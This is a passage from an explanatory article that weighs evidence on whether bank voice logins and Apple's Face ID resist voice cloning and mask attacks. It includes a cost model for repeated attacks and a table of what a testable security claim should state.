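Banks have since taken different approaches. HSBC UK (2020) credits Voice ID with stopping telephone fraud and reports that the bank was still enrolling about 16,000 customers a week in March 2020. HSBC also compares callers with known fraudsters' voices, which can catch a fraudster who speaks for himself but probably not one who plays a clone of the victim. Bank of Ireland chose voice biometrics after Cox's test (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for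 phone interactions*). Other bankers are working on additional checks, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

Amazon stopped offering its voice login service to new customers in May 2025 and planned to end support a year later. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes a consultant who blames the withdrawal on Amazon's poor handling of the product, so it isn't clear evidence that cloned voices defeated the service.

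Critics of voice logins overstate their case too. Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI has "fully defeated" voiceprints as a login. Cox got into one account at one bank after several failures, and the later attacks on commercial speaker verification were tested on only some products. These results are a good reason not to rely on a voice alone, but they don't show that voice cloning always works or that it works against all banks.

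### One success and a repeatable attack

A single success refutes a claim that nobody can fool a system. It doesn't show how much danger an ordinary customer is in, which depends on what it costs to repeat the attack. Let $F$ be the cost of developing the attack, $n$ the number of victims the attacker tries it on, $c$ the extra cost for each of them, and $p$ the chance that it works. The average cost of a successful break-in is then

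$$\frac{F/n + c}{p}$$

Suppose a mask costs $5,000 to develop and $200 per victim, and works half the time. A successful break-in costs $10,400 on average if the attacker targets one person, but only $410 if they target 1,000. Suppose a voice attack also costs $5,000 to develop but only $1 per victim, and works one time in ten. Against 1,000 people, a successful break-in costs $60 on average, so the voice attack is more dangerous for most customers even though it fails more often.

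Bkav's figure of $150 leaves out the most difficult parts of a real attack, which are capturing the victim's face in three dimensions and getting hold of the phone. Bkav says that hidden cameras in a room could capture the face in seconds, but it didn't demonstrate this. It first warned only people such as national leaders and billionaires, then warned everyone after the second mask, though the earlier advice fits the evidence better. A voice attacker needs a recording and some personal details, and can work from anywhere with a telephone. But Cox cloned his own voice, so his test doesn't show how well the method works with a poor recording of someone else.

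### Claims that have held so far

No test described here contradicts or confirms Apple's figure for random strangers. Confirming it would take about three million independent comparisons without a match. Apple is best placed to run such a test, but its public explanation of Face ID doesn't describe one.

Face ID has also resisted several serious attempts with masks. Wired hired a Hollywood make-up artist and an experienced biometric hacker, spent thousands of dollars, and copied one man's face in silicone, gelatine, vinyl, plaster and plastic. The artist spent 17 hours inserting eyebrow hairs, according to KQED. None of the masks unlocked the phone. The Wall Street Journal's silicone mask also failed, though Wired noted that it lacked proper eyebrows and had a visible edge.

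In 2018 Forbes had a gypsum head of its reporter printed from pictures that 50 cameras took at once. Sophos News (2018) reports that the head unlocked four Android phones, from LG, Samsung and OnePlus, though some needed the right lighting. The iPhone X rejected it. This comparison is more informative than Wired's result alone, because the head was good enough to fool other products.

These tests involved seven artefacts and an early version of Face ID. Even if the seven were a random sample of good masks, up to 35% of such masks could work, by the earlier calculation for tests with no successes. Wired also couldn't tell how close it had come, since the phone doesn't display its score. The tests support the claim that Face ID is hard to fool with a mask, at least for people with a month and a few thousand dollars, but they don't show that fooling it this way is impossible.

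The banks also made more modest claims. HSBC said in 2017 that Voice ID had proved more secure than PINs, passwords and memorable phrases, and Lloyds reported a significant fall in telephone banking fraud. These claims may well be right, because a thief can use a stolen PIN at once but has to do some work to clone a voice. But both banks relied on their own unpublished records, which may miss successful clones.

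### The parts of a testable claim

An outsider can check a claim of resistance only if it states six things:

| Part | What it should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | His skill, information and access | Joe Simmons was the customer's twin and had his account details |
| Artefacts | What the testers made, and from what source | Gypsum failed against the iPhone X, while Bkav's mixture of materials apparently worked |
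| Attempts | Tries per victim and number of victims | HSBC's system rejected seven tries and accepted the eighth |
| Threshold | The setting used, with its error rate for genuine users | Idiap's 86% came from a setting that also accepted 4% of strangers |
| Error bound | The highest success rate that the results still allow | Seven failed masks leave room for a rate of 35% |
| Date | When the test took place and on which version | Voice cloning can improve while the login stays the same |

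Lloyds' slogan about the voice and the fingerprint states none of them. With invented figures, a testable version might read:

> In March 2026, testers attacked version 5 of our voice login on the accounts of 300 customers who had volunteered. For each customer, they had five minutes of recorded speech, account details and a date of birth. They used three voice-cloning services and made up to three attempts per account at our normal threshold, which rejects 2% of genuine callers. They got into none of the accounts. With 95% confidence, this attack would succeed against fewer than 1% of such customers.

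Unlike the original slogan, which would have been just as true if the testers had got into all 300 accounts, the new version could turn out to be false. If another laboratory repeated the test under the same conditions and got into 30 of 300 accounts, the bank would have to withdraw its figure. If the laboratory succeeded only with a fourth cloning service, the figure would still hold for the original three, but the bank would need to test again before telling customers they were safe from cloned voices.
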